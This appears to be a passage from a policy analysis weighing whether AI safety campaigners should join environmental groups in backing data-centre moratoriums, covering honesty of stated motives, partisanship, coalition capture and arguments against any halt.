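Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, so he disagrees with the people who want an alliance largely about how likely that outcome is. In their favour, the demand went from a letter by environmental groups to a bill in Congress in under four months. But Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, so a national halt is unlikely before 2029. By then the giant sites due in 2028 would be running, and a halt would leave companies with far more compute than one imposed today.

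*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that the best outcome would be for Sanders's bill to make a pause a respectable subject in Washington and then fail. It also says a halt of 6 to 12 months could help if it delayed important decisions until a better president was in office. A reader objected that companies might keep finding better methods during a halt, then make a sudden jump when new computers arrived. If so, the halt would help only if researchers used the time for safety work. Sanders's bill at least requires federal approval of AI products before the halt ends, while New York's pause requires an environmental study.

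### If companies clean up

Companies can usually resolve an environmental objection to a data centre while keeping the computers running. McKibben and NRDC prefer that kind of solution, and polls show that a promise of clean power wins over many opponents. A safety campaigner who relies on environmental support could therefore lose it once companies buy enough solar panels.

Food & Water Watch's leaders might support a moratorium for longer than voters would. When Sanders introduced his bill, Mitch Jones, one of the group's directors, said that nobody had yet determined "if — not how" the industry could operate without harming people. That is an unusually strong position for an environmental group because it allows that no filter or tariff may be enough. But legislators decide when to end a moratorium, and most of them answer to voters who are easier to satisfy.

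Safety campaigners could write a safety condition into the law, as Sanders did, but the law's other supporters might still give it up in negotiations, as governments settled for a partial nuclear test ban when a full one proved too hard. Campaigners would therefore need allies who had agreed in advance to keep the condition. Safety and environmental groups do not seem to have published any such agreement.

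Some critics think a halt would also harm the environment. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, and that hampering them would repeat the mistake of blocking nuclear power. The comparison is weak because utilities that cancelled reactors mostly burned coal instead, while companies that couldn't build data centres would leave some computing undone. Emissions would rise only if the work moved to older sites or dirtier grids, which could happen if a halt covered one country and companies built in another.

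### Honest reasons and borrowed ones

A campaigner can honestly support one measure for several reasons. Someone who fears losing control of AI and also lives near unfiltered gas turbines can give both reasons for a moratorium. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published by his Senate office, Bernie Sanders cites electricity bills, water and the climate alongside scientists' warnings about extinction. The American Association of University Professors announced its endorsement of his bill in similar terms, to protect "local communities and humanity".

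Campaigners mislead people when they give a reason they do not hold. A safety campaigner who thinks a planned data centre will use hardly any water, but tells the neighbours it will empty their wells, is lying to them. A subtler case is probably more common. A campaigner may sincerely believe that gas turbines are polluting a town, but also think that filters would solve the problem. If that campaigner gives pollution as the reason for wanting a moratorium, the residents are misled even though every stated fact is true. They may accept filters as a fair compromise and then find that their ally keeps fighting. The campaigner could avoid this by saying openly that clean power would not be enough, and why.

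By that standard, the LessWrong writer who would "tolerate" parts of a moratorium in return for influence is making an ordinary political bargain. It would be dishonest only if the writer hid the terms from the other side.

In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar accused the bill's sponsors of insincerity, arguing that they had started with the moratorium and then gathered enough fears to support it. She wrote that none of those fears, pursued in good faith, would lead to a halt on building. Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on AI. She has a point about electricity bills and pollution, which payment rules and filters can address. She is less convincing about safety, because a national halt would slow frontier training, and someone who wants that has a straightforward reason to support it.

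Her claim about motives is harder to prove. Nat Purser, who opposes the moratorium, thinks Sanders's safety argument is genuine. She noted in Asterisk that he had warned Ronald Reagan in 1982 that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on Earth. But she also found it revealing that one of Sanders's public statements put electricity, the environment and jobs first, while the bill opens with fears about AI. In February, Sanders said in his Senate office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that concerns about data centres' environmental impact were "very real" but not the only ones. People who make both arguments can honestly change the emphasis to suit the audience, as long as they don't say anything they doubt themselves.

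Masley mainly argues that safety campaigners would lose people's trust by repeating false claims about water or electricity. They are asking people to believe something that sounds like science fiction and that most people can't check. Because people can check the environmental claims, Masley expects them to dismiss the campaigners' warnings about AI too if those claims are false. He also expects safety groups that repeat false claims to attract supporters who don't care much about evidence. He compares the situation to the 1930s, when physicists could foresee nuclear weapons but not how countries would behave once they had them, and says open debate was more important then than getting everyone to accept one story.

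He believes no safety group is knowingly spreading false statistics, but some are careless. PauseAI's environmental page reports that training one model can use more electricity than 100 American homes do in a year. That figure is far too low for current models, as Grok 4's final training run used as much as a town of 4,000 people. The page also puts data-centre emissions at "billions of tons" of carbon dioxide, but the IEA expects only about 350 million tonnes a year even in 2035. Food & Water Watch cites a 31% rise in household electricity rates since 2020 alongside the claim that growing demand can raise prices. The rise may be accurate, but general inflation explains much of it, and growing demand was associated with lower prices in state data up to 2024.

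Nobody seems to have tested whether false claims reduce public trust in safety groups. A reader who agreed with Masley admitted that it was hard to see public debate rewarding honesty at all. Even if Masley is right, his argument counts only against false claims. Campaigners can still cite the nitrogen dioxide in Memphis or the capacity charges in PJM, which researchers and market monitors have measured. Masley thinks most residents would accept data centres if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits, but those two cases are a reason to doubt that this is true everywhere.

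He also worries that people who think AI wastes water will conclude that it is useless, avoid it and never see how capable it has become. Annenberg's survey gives some reason to doubt this. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country, though they may have meant harm to privacy or jobs.

### The risk of becoming a party cause

The *risky strategy* post warns that a moratorium from Sanders could let opponents portray all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism. Technology leaders who turned right in 2024, partly in reaction to progressive policies, already influence Trump's AI policy, and the post predicts that they would use this association against every later safety law.

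Safety campaigners could lose some of their broad political support by using the environmental argument. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The statement did not mention the environment. The House moratorium bill, by contrast, started with only Democratic sponsors. In November, Times Republican reported, Jim McGovern called on "Americans from across the political spectrum" to demand a moratorium, but he did so at an event with fellow House Democrats.

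The movement outside Congress is much less partisan than the bill. Most Republicans in November's exit polls opposed a local data centre, Josh Hawley has supported a national moratorium, and Turner Lee and West note that the Republican Nancy Mace has backed a moratorium in South Carolina. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, praises conservative farmers in Michigan who fought a data centre there. Safety groups could limit the danger of partisanship by working with both parties and avoiding a bill that only one supports, though that would rule out supporting the only national moratorium bill that includes their demands.

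Masley fears a different political harm. If voters think banning data centres is the toughest position on AI, a politician can win credit for a ban that barely affects frontier companies, and voters may then see no need for laws on AI models. His argument, like the case for an alliance, depends on several empirical claims. There is good evidence that most victories so far have been local and that local victories hardly slow frontier AI, but much less evidence that they reduce support for safety laws. New York had passed the RAISE Act before it paused data centres, and two months after the pause Hochul was considering kill switches. In the Oregon survey, most voters wanted both safety tests for powerful models and a block on AI data centres. One state and one poll cannot settle the matter, but so far voters seem willing to support both kinds of measure.

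On this evidence, safety campaigners have good reason to support a national moratorium openly on safety grounds, and to work with environmental groups that know this is their motive. They have much less reason to spend their small budgets on local planning disputes, which can also spread frontier computing across smaller buildings, where Masley thinks governments would find training runs harder to detect.

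### Losing control of the coalition

A large coalition can also end up serving someone else's interests. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that many in PauseAI have little understanding of political strategy and are trying to unite environmentalists, AI ethicists and copyright lobbyists when there are so many possible AI policies. A commenter on the PauseAI post described how skilled political operators could take over public anger that amateurs had gathered. His example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to control American railroads and which the railroads arguably came to use against their competitors. He suggested that AI companies could similarly set up a sham safety body that exempted their own research. He did not think this was likely enough to justify giving up on a public movement.

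Something similar could happen with electricity, where Google and Microsoft already support payment rules that they can easily afford.

PauseAI's organisers answer that a movement can protect itself with a demand that is hard to alter. They want careful policy drafting, trained local leaders and a culture in which members watch for industry tricks. PauseAI UK's organisers add that the demand is in the group's name. These safeguards may work inside a single-issue group, but they would do less in an alliance with groups such as Food & Water Watch, whose members joined for other reasons and whose leaders would decide for themselves when to accept a deal. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* makes a more specific recommendation: any federal moratorium should bar Washington from overriding state laws. That would stop companies from accepting a weak national pause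 in exchange for the end of stricter state rules.

### Arguments against any halt

Some people oppose a halt to data-centre construction whatever its supporters' reasons. Turner Lee and West argue that moratoriums may calm residents for a while but will not slow projects already under way. They prefer public reporting on each site, legally binding protection for electricity customers, and agreements that give the host community a share of the benefits. If a state imposes a pause, they want officials to use the time to collect data and consult residents.

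They are right about the state and local measures passed so far, most of which exempt projects under construction. Sanders's bill would stop those projects too. The oversight they recommend also applies to buildings, so a town could learn from it how much water a campus uses, but not whether the model training inside is safe. Safety campaigners who accepted their advice would still need a separate law on AI models.

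Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a ban on building a "tempting shortcut" that takes the place of democratic control over how AI develops. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the AI safeguards group Public First Action, thinks the two are connected. He warned that if the White House's limited regulations fail, "plan B is Bernie at the moment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A credible threat of a moratorium might then persuade companies to accept milder rules on their models. Amodei called for a law on audits and testing after the midterms, but he had already been arguing for a slower pace, so it is unclear whether the threat influenced him.

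Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, told the same newspaper that a moratorium would harm America's competitiveness and risk "rationing access to digital services". He is probably right about rationing, since a national halt would tend to restrict everyday uses of AI first.

The argument about China is strongest against a halt of several years, because American companies could lose their lead. People who fear AI catastrophe must then judge whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American lead with faster development, and no measurement can settle that. The *risky strategy* post argues that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous, and calls for a treaty banning superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring data centres in both countries.

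McRedmond hoped that politicians would be less likely to cite national security when dismissing climate reasons for slowing AI than when dismissing safety reasons. This has not happened at the national level, since Burgum and Fetterman used the China argument against a moratorium that environmental groups were the first to request. He may be right about towns, since a planning board in Indiana has no reason to think about China when it votes on noise and water.
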